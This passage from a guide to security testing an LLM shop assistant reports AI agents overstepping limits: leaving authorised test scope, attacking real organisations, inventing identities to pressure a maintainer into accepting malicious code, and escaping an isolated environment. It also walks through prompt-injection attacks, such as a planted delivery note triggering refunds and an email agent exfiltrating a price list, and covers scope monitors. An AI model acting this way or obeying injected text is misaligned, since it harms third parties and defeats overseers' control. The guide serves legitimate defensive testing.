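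It is also difficult to find a starting score. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) rates attacks on a hypothetical medical assistant by borrowing the CVSS values of published vulnerabilities in other products. This gives a rough idea of how easy an attack would be. But the harm from a prompt injection depends on what the assistant can do, so the shop should not copy the score of a chatbot that has no refund tool.

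OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, which builds on CVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics:

- acting without human approval
- power over external tools
- control through natural language
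- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- poor visibility of its reasoning and actions
- memory
- changing identities or permissions
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The score then follows from two equations:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten values ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

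Suppose a flaw in the shop's assistant has a CVSS score of 5.0. The assistant might score 1 for acting without approval and for natural-language control, 0.5 for its tools, unpredictability, visibility and memory, and 0 for the rest. These values add up to 4. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97, or 1.94. Without effective protection, the final score is 6.9, in the medium band.

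AIVSS scores reflect the agent's powers, which CVSS scores alone may not. In OWASP's example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 receives an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the original flaw, which is sensible advice for a confused-deputy problem.

Most of the ten values, however, describe the agent rather than the flaw, so a trivial bug in a powerful agent can get a large score increase. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong protection would reduce the shop's score to 4.6, below the original 5.0. The assessor's opinion of the protections can therefore affect the score more than anything the tester measured. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional, and advises users to compare severity bands instead of decimals and never to average the scores.

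Neither CVSS nor AIVSS has an entry for the measured success rate, so an attack that works 80% of the time could receive the same score as one that works 2% of the time. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider severity an open problem and suggest considering how reliably the attack works and whether the result is reversible. They offer a simpler three-level scale, in which an incorrect but harmless output is low severity, a misleading but reversible one is medium, and an unauthorised action or serious harm is high.

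For most tests, the parties should agree on a scale like this in advance and write examples from the client's business beside each level. The tester can also report a CVSS or AIVSS score if the client's procedures require one. The tester should report the success rate separately, so the client can see whether a finding is serious because the attack works often or because a single success would do serious harm. Testers should be careful about using a language model to assign ratings. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, misjudge the CVSS severity of bug reports. Those models are now old, but testers still need to check a newer model's ratings against human ones.

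### Leaked system prompts and bare jailbreaks

The parties may still disagree about two common results, a leaked system prompt and a jailbreak that has no further effect.

The argument against counting a leaked system prompt as a successful attack is that the client should never have relied on its secrecy. OWASP's 2025 list of risks, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote, says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". On this view, leaking a harmless prompt is not a flaw, but putting a password in the prompt is, even if nobody has extracted it.

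A leaked system prompt can help an attacker by revealing tool names or the wording of rules. The leak may also show that a user can override the client's instructions, which matters if the only rule against refunding strangers is in the prompt. The tester still has to show that the assistant will break that rule.

A tester should report a leaked prompt as a vulnerability if it contains a credential, personal data or anything else the client has good reason to protect. If the prompt contains only a request to be polite, the tester can mention the leak as an observation without a severity rating. If it contains a security rule, the tester should try to break the rule and rate the result of that attack.

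A jailbreak alone is harder to classify because the harm may be to the client's reputation. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2023 case in which a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new car after the user told it to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot didn't disclose any data, but the vendor withdrew it. The dealership could have counted this as a successful attack if its objectives had included "the chatbot must not agree to prices".

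Persuading a shop's LLM assistant to write malicious software is a finding if the shop has an objective against it, perhaps because the model provider might suspend the shop's account. Otherwise, it is behavioural susceptibility. Either way, the tester should not rate it the same as a stolen refund just because both began with a prompt that got past the model's rules.

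## Which techniques may testers use, and when must they stop?

To find out whether a delivery note can trigger a refund, the tester has to put a malicious one where the shop's assistant will read it. If the attack works on the live system, the shop pays a real refund. The client and tester should therefore agree in advance which kinds of techniques the tester may use and under what conditions.

Some techniques should require the client's approval rather than be always allowed or always banned. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* sorts techniques into three groups. The firm's testers may scan a network at low volume without asking, need the client's approval to create accounts or impersonate a customer, and may never launch denial-of-service attacks. Praetorian wrote these rules for company networks, but the grouping works for LLM applications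 too.

Other parts of the rules fit less well. Praetorian gives clients two business days to answer a request for approval, which is a long wait in a ten-day test, so the shop should name someone who can answer the same day. Praetorian also treats every system as in scope unless the client excludes it. The shop's assistant connects to other companies' systems, and a forgotten exclusion could lead the tester into one of them, so a list of systems the tester may attack is safer.

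### Planted text and shared memory

Anything a tester publishes may reach people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an AI model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a hacking exercise, having mistaken the registry for part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A tester who posts a malicious review on the shop's live site takes a similar risk, since the assistant may read it while answering a real customer.

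Planted text is safest where the assistant will read it only when serving a test account, such as in the delivery note for an invented order. If the attack requires planting text somewhere public, the instruction should be harmless to strangers who trigger it. It could be to refund one invented order or to include a meaningless code word in the reply. Either result would show that the assistant follows instructions from outsiders.

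Shared memory and document indexes need stricter conditions, because text planted there stays after the conversation ends and could affect customers for weeks. The client should give the tester a separate memory and index. Restoring a snapshot after the test also works in a copy, but in a live index it would erase any real updates made during the test. If the client can't separate the tester's entries from everyone else's, it should not allow these tests on the live system.

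### Real actions, real data and real people

Nobody can recall an email once the application has sent it to a stranger, so the client can set a recipient allowlist, which names the only addresses the application may write to during the test. A similar list can restrict refunds to test cards. The mail server and payment system should enforce these lists, rather than the system prompt, because the tester is trying to make the model disobey its prompt.

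*SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter of an online handbook for AI red teams, suggests a rule that testers never try to access live customer data without explicit authorisation and supervision. Testers could still receive such data by accident, for example if the language model answers a question about an invented customer with a real customer's address. The tester should then stop that line of attack, ask for nothing more and tell the client.

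Social engineering means deceiving people to get access or information. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* for application reviews bars testers from interacting with people at all. This is hard to obey if the assistant passes difficult conversations to support staff, because a tester posing as an angry customer may end up lying to an employee. The client can send such conversations to a test queue instead.

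Testing a human approval step needs a separate decision. Suppose staff must approve refunds above £100, and the tester wants to know whether the assistant can mislead them into approving a false one. That is social engineering, even if the tester never speaks to anyone. The test is useful, but a senior manager should agree to it, and the report should not name any employee who is deceived.

Tests for illegal or dangerous content can leave the tester holding material that would help a criminal. The scope should name the permitted categories and exclude any that the law or the model provider forbids. A harmless substitute topic is often enough. For example, if the client has told its assistant never to give investment advice, the tester can use that topic to check whether the client's own filter works. The result is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse something worse, since providers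 train models to treat dangerous subjects differently. If the client also needs to know that, the tester should stop once the reply shows that the model is complying, and record the category instead of the full answer.

### Running up the bill

Model providers usually charge by the token, and an agent may run its model many times to answer one message. An attacker can exploit this by sending requests that are unusually expensive to process. The tester can demonstrate the problem without causing a large bill, by measuring a few requests and multiplying:

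Hourly cost = cost of the most expensive request × requests allowed per hour for each account × number of accounts

Suppose an ordinary question costs the shop 1p, the tester finds one that costs 60p, and the application allows each account 100 requests an hour. An attacker with one account could cost the shop £60 an hour, or £1,440 a day. The tester can make a rough estimate of this from ten of the 60p requests, which cost £6, and can use ordinary 1p questions to check that the hourly limit works.

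The client may also want to know whether its spending cap works. The tester can set the cap to £5 in a copy of the application and see whether requests stop when spending reaches it. Some caps may only send a warning, which is little help when nobody is there to act on it. On the live system, reaching a shared cap could take the assistant offline for everyone, so the tester needs a separate budget.

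Ordinary testing can be expensive too. Three hundred tries of an attack that costs 60p each time would come to £180, so the rules should set a maximum number of requests per minute and a maximum spend per day. Praetorian similarly limits password guessing across many accounts to one attempt per account per hour.

### Evidence and clean-up

The tester should collect enough evidence to prove a finding and no more. If a canary shows that one customer can read another's record, the tester has no reason to copy real records as well. Conversation logs are harder to minimise, because the tester needs them for the retest and they contain whatever the assistant revealed. One solution is to keep the prompts and configuration until the retest, but delete replies containing real personal data as soon as the client has confirmed the finding. The contract should give a deletion date for each kind of record,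 including copies held by the tester's suppliers.

Each piece of planted text should carry its own code. The tester keeps a register of where each piece is, when it was planted and what it should do. The code should look neutral. Staff would recognise a label such as "authorised security test" more easily, but the model would also read it and might behave differently.

Material left behind by a test can distort later tests as well as endanger outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case in its *Incident Report*. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, one AI agent left accounts, files and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents working on the same exercise found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material and notify the people the agents had contacted.

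After a tester deletes a planted document at its source, the index may still keep a copy, and the assistant's memory may hold a summary without the code. The tester should therefore wait for the index to update, search it and the memory for each code, and repeat the question that triggered the attack in a new conversation. The client should run the same checks. *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* also has the client confirm that the testers' access has ended.

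### When to stop

The sample rules in *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* require testers to report a critical vulnerability within an hour and pause until the client advises them. If they find a way to run their own code on a server, they must collect evidence and go no further. An LLM application needs additional stop conditions. For the shop, they might be:

| Event | What stops | Immediate action | Who can restart it |
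|---|---|---|---|
| A real person's data appears | That line of attack | Tell the client and secure the minimum evidence | The client's data-protection lead |
| Planted text reaches a real customer | All tests with planted text | Remove the text and give the client its code and location | The senior manager on the contact list |
| An email or payment goes outside the allowlist | All tests of tools | Disable the tool | The tool's owner |
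| Spending reaches the daily limit | All automated testing | Stop the scripts and check for a runaway loop | The client's technical contact |
| The model provider sends a warning | All tests through that provider | Forward the warning to the client | The client, once the provider has replied |
| Signs of a real intruder appear | The whole test | Preserve the logs and telephone the client | The senior manager on the contact list |
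| The tester's software contacts a system outside the scope | The automated run | Disconnect it and inform the client | The client, after the tester has repaired and checked the limit |

The client should also be able to stop the test without the tester's help, for example by revoking the tester's keys. Both sides should try this before the test begins. But a fast stop depends on someone noticing the problem. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had started three days earlier.

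### Switching off defences

Some defences slow a tester down without revealing much about the target. Microsoft tells clients to turn off automatic blocking in the web application firewall, which screens requests to a website, but to leave the firewall running. Microsoft also has them disable programs that lock out an address after repeated failures. The shop could relax its account lockouts for the same reason. Any exemption should cover only the tester's accounts and addresses and expire with the test, or it will weaken protection against real attackers.

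An input filter that screens for prompt injection is different, because it affects whether an attack works. If an attack succeeds with the filter off, a customer may still be unable to carry it out today, so the tester should repeat it with the filter on and report both results. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the company had removed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

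Relaxing alarms also limits what the test can show. Microsoft has testers attack from a single disclosed address, partly to avoid setting off alarms. This prevents confusion, but it can't show whether the client's staff would notice an attacker who keeps changing address. Logging should stay on throughout, because without logs neither side can reconstruct what happened.

### When the tester uses AI

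A client should assume that the tester will use a language model unless the contract forbids it. In the survey for *Beyond Automation*, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used one for that work in the past year. The respondents were volunteers and nearly all appeared to be in mainland China, so the share may differ elsewhere. The contract should state which models the tester may use and whether the client's data may go to their providers.

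The same researchers ran an experiment with 40 testers, matched in 20 pairs mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair used Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical network with four zones, three of which they could reach only by breaking through the first. Each received one starting address and a statement of the authorised scope. The researchers used screen recordings and logs to count out-of-scope actions, such as an operation against an unauthorised machine or a scan of an unauthorised part of the network.

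Fifteen of the 20 testers with a model went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without one. Testers with a model made 505 out-of-scope attempts, and those without made eight. Four people made 87% of the 505, but when they and their partners in the other group are excluded, 11 of 16 testers with a model still went out of scope, compared with two of 16 without. Testers with a model also found more weaknesses, an average of 15.3 each compared with 5.6, so banning models would mean finding fewer weaknesses.

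Part of the difference may be that assisted testers had more opportunity to leave the scope. Thirteen of them had findings on internal machines, compared with three unassisted testers, and a tester who gets further in will see more networks to stray into. But opportunity can't explain all of the difference, because at least two assisted testers left the scope without any internal findings, and the same agent running alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without getting inside. The experiment covered one model and one network, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

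The logs show agents going outside the authorised scope. One tester asked the agent to check its connection to two authorised subnets, or sections of the network, and it found another and tested that too. In another case, the agent suggested an out-of-scope network, the tester selected that option, and the agent treated the selection as authorisation. It later recognised that the network was not in the original scope, but continued anyway. A third agent refused to leave the scope, then left it later in the same run. When a tester explicitly ruled out an agent's proposed targets, the agent left them alone. But one instruction can set off a long series of commands, and nobody can easily check them all. The rules should therefore allow only the client to extend the scope, and only in writing.

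Writing the limits more formally may not help much. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the rules. In one, an agent had to look for a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing any ticket's owner, but it could get the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself.

The agents stayed in scope in 34% to 87% of runs, depending on the model. The 87% came from a weak model that completed only 12% of the tasks even without restrictions. When the researchers replaced a casual message with a formal brief containing rules of engagement, the average violation rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points. Most real tests offer some permitted way to make progress, so violations should be less common in practice.

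*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that every model that checked a coding agent's actions missed fewer out-of-scope ones when it had an explicit statement of the scope. But the researchers used complete and correct statements, and none of the requests was malicious. A client should still write the scope clearly, but an agent may ignore it when its goal lies outside that scope.

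### Limits outside the model

A written limit can also be wrong. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic found only six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, but the earliest dated from April and the review did not begin until July.

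AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Both organisations had removed safeguards to see what the models could do, so these incidents don't show how often a commercial test would go wrong, but they do show why the network should restrict an agent. The tester can run the agent on a machine that connects only to the agreed targets and the service that hosts the agent's model. Before the test, the tester should try some forbidden addresses and confirm that every attempt fails. Someone should also watch the logs during the run, because isolation can fail. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed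 in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

Credentials can also limit what a tester does. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed models' out-of-scope requests to see which ones different kinds of credential would permit. Two additional safeguards, one of which tied a credential to its holder, prevented no more harmful actions than restricting the credential to the task. The shop could therefore give the tester a key that works only for invented orders and expires when the test ends.

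Limits on the tester's machine do not control the application under attack. If the tester's agent sends the shop's assistant a permitted message and the assistant then emails a stranger, that email does not pass through the tester's firewall. The client therefore still needs the recipient allowlist and the test payment system.

The tester's agent may also read hostile text, including text that the tester planted. One of the rules for AI testers in *ATOBench* (2026) is to treat everything the target returns as evidence and never as instructions. The rule is sensible, but it is only an instruction, and a model may fail to follow it. The agent should therefore not have access to other clients' data or passwords.

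### Automated scope checks

A firewall can block an address, but can't easily detect when a request to a permitted address would break a rule such as "do not change ticket ownership". One proposed solution is to have a second model check each action before the agent carries it out. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested eight models as checkers on 4,897 actions, 7.7% of which professional penetration testers had judged out of scope.

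One checker caught 94% of violations, the most of any, but it flagged 19% of all actions, and about six in ten of those flags were wrong. At that rate, a run of 40 actions would pause seven or eight times. When given only a general policy instead of the limits of the particular test, seven of the eight checkers caught fewer than 5% of violations. The researchers did not test whether hostile text could fool a checker, so checkers should supplement network limits, not replace them.

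dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes a check that does not depend on a model's judgement. A signed digital token lists the permitted machines, web addresses, types of action and dates, and software checks every action against it. The token can narrow the scope during a run but never widen it. The case study compared ways of judging findings, with a single run of each on one target, so it is not evidence that the scope check works.

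The same design includes a log that reveals tampering. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H calculates the fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the tester should send the client the latest hash every day.

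A model can also review the log after a run. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell et al.) used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for violations, and an expert then reviewed 100 of the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The expert found no violations that the model had missed, but 14 of the 50 runs the model had flagged were within scope. Reviewing the log with a model comes too late to prevent harm, but it greatly reduces how much a person has to read. The client should receive the complete log and the flagged actions, because a testing firm has a reason to overlook its own violations.

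## What do the OWASP documents and MITRE ATLAS add to conventional methods?

A client and tester can work out objectives, attackers and techniques from the client's own business, but they may overlook attacks that other companies already know about. Public documents on AI security reduce this risk, and clients often ask for a test "against OWASP" or "aligned with MITRE". Such requests are ambiguous, because between them the two organisations publish three kinds of document:

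- A list of risks names things that can go wrong, such as an assistant disclosing private data. OWASP's main one for this purpose is the Top 10 for LLM Applications.
- A catalogue of techniques describes what attackers do, such as hiding instructions in an email. MITRE calls its catalogue ATLAS.
- A test procedure describes what testers do, and in what order. OWASP has published both a guide and a manual.

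The security company HiddenLayer similarly uses the Top 10 to decide what to test and OWASP's guide to decide how to test it. A client still needs the authorisation, contacts and exclusions that PTES and SP 800-115 describe, whichever of these documents it chooses.

### The ten risks in the 2026 list

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of the Top 10 on 3 August 2026. SC Media lists the entries in order, and the last column below shows how each one applies to the shop.

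| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | How it could affect the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A delivery note gives the assistant instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A customer sees another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can refund orders that have nothing to do with the current customer |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The shop installs a model that someone has tampered with |
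| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | False examples in the training data skew refund decisions |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One message sets off hundreds of model calls |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a 90-day returns policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the system prompt or the refund tool's description |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document index returns another customer's records |
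| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The shop's web page runs a script contained in a reply |

OWASP both moved and widened some entries. Hidden context exposure replaces system prompt leakage and also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. A tester who plants a canary only in the system prompt would miss part of this risk, and should plant another in a tool description.

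According to Infosecurity Magazine, the causes of excessive agency are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Each cause needs a different test. For the shop, the tester would check whether the assistant can call tools it doesn't need, whether the refund tool works on other people's orders, and whether large refunds go through without approval.

Improper output handling fell five places, the largest move in either direction, although OWASP expanded the category to include software that automatically fetches links in a reply. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, thinks it fell because other risks became more urgent, not because it became safer. Its lower rank is not a good reason for a client to drop tests for it.

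### How votes and incidents produced the ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then used text classifiers and found 6,639 records detailed enough to use. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking.

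The votes still counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, a risk that scored 10 on votes and 0 on incidents would get 7.5 overall, which beats a risk that scored 7 on both.

This matters most for prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach a public database because companies work hard to prevent prompt injection. That is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed. For example, a refund triggered by a prompt injection in a delivery note could look like any other refund in the shop's accounts.

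Misinformation has the opposite pattern, with many recorded incidents but few votes. Part of the gap may exist because anyone who reads a false answer can report it to the databases. According to the security company Invicti, votes and incidents match most clearly for excessive agency. That makes it the best-supported of the recent changes, so the shop has good reason to test its refund tool's permissions thoroughly.

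Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes that ranking. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. This may be true of an agent that maintains software, but it is a weak argument for letting a customer-service assistant issue refunds to strangers.

The ranking combines the concerns and incidents of many organisations, so a client should not copy it as its own order of priorities. An assistant with no document index needs few tests for the ninth entry, while the tenth could be the shop's worst problem if its website displays replies carelessly. The list is more useful for finding gaps in a test's scope. For example, HackerOne's smaller add-on test covers six of the ten topics but leaves out excessive agency, which is now third on the list.

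### The separate list for agents

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The excessive agency entry in the LLM list refers readers to it for cases where the model acts on its own instead of serving as one component. The shop's assistant is an agent, so its tester should use both lists. Where the lists overlap, the tester can run an attack once and record it under both.

The LLM list also has mappings to other frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST's guidance and CWE (the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws). SC Media counts nine outside frameworks. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a separate crosswalk between its guidance and established security and compliance frameworks. These mappings help a client who must report the same finding to several audiences, but they don't show whether the assessor tested for a given risk.

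The leaders mainly recommend designing the surrounding system so that a fooled model cannot do serious damage, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Dave Hayes of the login-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would therefore spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access.

The same principle could guide how the shop divides its tester's time. If the tester spends all ten days looking for a prompt that works, nobody will learn how much damage that prompt could do. The shop could reserve two or three days for sending crafted tool calls directly to its software, as if an injection had already succeeded.

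### The guide's four layers

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four layers, each with its own checklist:

- Model evaluation covers weaknesses of the model itself, such as bias and toxic output.
- Implementation evaluation covers the prompts, filters and other guardrails around it.
- System evaluation covers the whole application, including APIs, storage and connections to other services.
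- Runtime evaluation covers how people and other agents might manipulate the application while it operates.

A malicious delivery note might pass through all four layers. The model may tend to follow instructions in documents, the shop's filter may miss them, the payment software may not check the order's owner, and an employee may approve the refund without reading it. Testing each layer separately shows which defences failed, whereas a single successful attack shows only that the defences together did not stop it.

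The first layer should be scoped carefully because it includes bias and toxicity. A client that orders "all four layers" is therefore also ordering a content test, which requires extra prompts and judges. Testing this layer may also involve attacking the provider's safeguards, which can require the provider's permission. OWASP advises everyone involved to agree on the scope and objectives to avoid misunderstandings.

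Some clients have less freedom to narrow the test. OWASP gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which protects customers against copyright claims over AI output. Start-ups that want this protection must conduct red teaming that covers copyright problems and content abuse as well as security. These clients should give the tester the exact requirement before agreeing a price.

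OWASP AI Exchange uses a different set of four layers for penetration tests of agents: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. It treats retrieval separately, in five layers from taking in documents to generating the answer. A contract should name the layers, because "four layers" alone is ambiguous.

OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer, and the AI Exchange gives more practical detail. The Exchange tells testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. It also tells them to test single messages and long conversations separately, because an assistant that refuses a request in the first message may agree to it by the tenth, after the attacker has reworded it a little each time.

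### The manual's eight phases

OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual, released in 2026, covers a test from preparation to repair. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases. In the first, the team defines objectives, assembles people with the right mix of skills and sets rules of engagement. The last column of the table below lists a decision the client must make in each phase.

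| Phase | What the testers do | What the client should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Set objectives, skills and rules of engagement | Who approves the objectives |
| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Study the target, for example by guessing the model family from how it refuses requests | Whether to save time by naming the model |
| Surface mapping | Chart entry points, data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails | Who supplies the list of components |
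| Exploitation | Try injections, jailbreaks, poisoning, model extraction, and attacks hidden in images, audio or code | Which of these it and its suppliers permit |
| Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts the conversation or reaches restricted actions | Whether the tester has a separate memory to corrupt |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Measure what data an attack exposed, how far it spread and how severe it was | Where the tester must stop |
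| Evaluation and reporting | Calculate success rates and other measures | How many tries each attack needs |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Turn successful attacks into alerts and repeatable tests | Whether the price includes this work |

Testers who know PTES will recognise most of this sequence. The persistence phase is less familiar because the attacker's foothold may be a sentence in the assistant's memory instead of a program on a server. The evaluation phase is also less familiar because it uses machine learning measures such as recall (the share of real cases that a detector finds) and pass@k, which for attacks would be the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds.

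A conventional report describes a flaw and recommends a repair. In the manual's final phase, the tester also pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule, and turns the attack into a test that runs automatically whenever developers change the application. These tests would be valuable to the shop, since one edit to its system prompt could bring back an old weakness. But they take time to write and check, so a firm that quotes only for a report may refuse to provide them.

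On 1 July 2026, NeuralTrust described the manual as both version 1.0 and a draft open for public comment. OWASP's project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, still lists it as version 1.0, so the version number alone does not show whether OWASP has finished revising it. A contract that refers to the manual should attach a dated copy.

### Choosing a testing firm

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is for clients choosing a firm or an automated tool. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots and document-retrieval applications, from advanced ones, such as tool-calling agents, systems built on MCP, and multi-agent systems. For both, it lists good and bad signs in a vendor's offer and covers realistic threat models, rigorous evaluation, tool quality, and governance.

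The criteria are meant to help buyers recognise superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. A firm selling one might send thousands of known jailbreaks to the shop's assistant and report how many produced rude or forbidden text. The number would look impressive, but the shop wouldn't learn whether someone could misuse the refund tool. Under OWASP's classification, the assistant is an advanced system because it has that tool.

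The shop can easily test a bidder's understanding by describing the assistant and asking how the firm would show that a malicious delivery note can trigger a refund. A good answer would mention a test order, an innocent user's request, the payment record and comparison runs without the note. The shop can also ask for an anonymised finding from an earlier test of an agent. A firm that can supply only screenshots of offensive replies may be offering only jailbreak testing.

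### ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS uses the same format for AI systems. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its techniques are ways of achieving those aims, and some have narrower sub-techniques. Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0051 for LLM Prompt Injection. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies.

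Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model or learning about its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which includes training a substitute model to practise on. Conventional testers will therefore find most of the attackers' goals familiar and mainly need to learn new techniques.

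The number of techniques in ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, in autumn 2025. By 12 August 2026, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A scope that refers to ATLAS should therefore give the version.

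Many of the additions to ATLAS concern agents. Version 5.0.0 added techniques for corrupting an agent's memory, conversation and configuration. In January 2026, MITRE added the use of a victim's agent as a channel for controlling compromised systems. In March it added tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool that agents trust. On 31 July it divided tool poisoning into three sub-techniques, based on whether the attacker changes the tool's description, its code or its results.

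These distinctions would improve the shop's test of a malicious supplier. With a dummy version of the courier's server, the tester can try each variant separately:

- A poisoned description can influence the assistant even if it never calls the tool, because the model may read the descriptions of all connected tools together. The tester should therefore connect the dummy server and ask about something unrelated to deliveries.
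- Poisoned code does not need to fool the model at all. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently copies it to the attacker. Only the network traffic or the tool's own records would reveal this.
- Poisoned results arrive in the answer to a normal request, such as the status of a parcel.

ATLAS also includes what MITRE calls a rug pull, in which a supplier publishes a legitimate tool, waits for people to adopt it and then issues a malicious update. A test cannot detect an update issued after the test ends, but the tester can check whether the shop would install one without review.

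MITRE rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS now has a filter for these ratings, which a client with a small budget could use to limit testing to realized techniques. In version 2026.07, that would exclude indirect prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools, which are rated as demonstrated and are what the shop most needs to test.

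The ratings can also be inconsistent. MITRE rates extracting a system prompt as feasible and discovering one as demonstrated, although the two entries describe much the same attack. The ratings are better evidence that an attack is possible than for ruling one out.

The case studies show how techniques combine. In one exercise, reposted by PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company Zenity found an email inbox managed by an AI agent. They used prompt injection to learn which data sources and tools the agent had, then wrote a prompt that made the agent retrieve private customer data and email it out. Microsoft fixed the problem and the original prompts no longer work, but testers can still reuse the sequence of steps.

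ATLAS does not provide success criteria or specify how often testers should repeat an attack. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to connect these playbooks to Caldera, its tool for automated attack exercises. The playbooks would help a client repeat the same test after a repair, but they would be less realistic because a real attacker changes approach after a failure.

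### One email and one leaked file

The OWASP lists and the ATLAS catalogue can describe the same attack in different ways. Suppose the shop gives its employees a second assistant, which summarises email, searches company files and sends messages. An outsider emails a warehouse worker about a delivery and includes an instruction for the assistant to find the shop's supplier price list and send it to an outside address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant produces one and also sends the price list to that address.

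The worker was never allowed to open the price list, but the assistant could because its file search runs under a service account that can read everything.

| Step | OWASP 2026 entry | ATLAS technique | Ordinary weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows an instruction in the email | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | None, since an inbox has to accept email from strangers |
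| It finds and opens the price list | Excessive agency | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | The file search does not check the worker's permissions |
| It emails the file to the outsider | Sensitive information disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | The email tool accepts any recipient |

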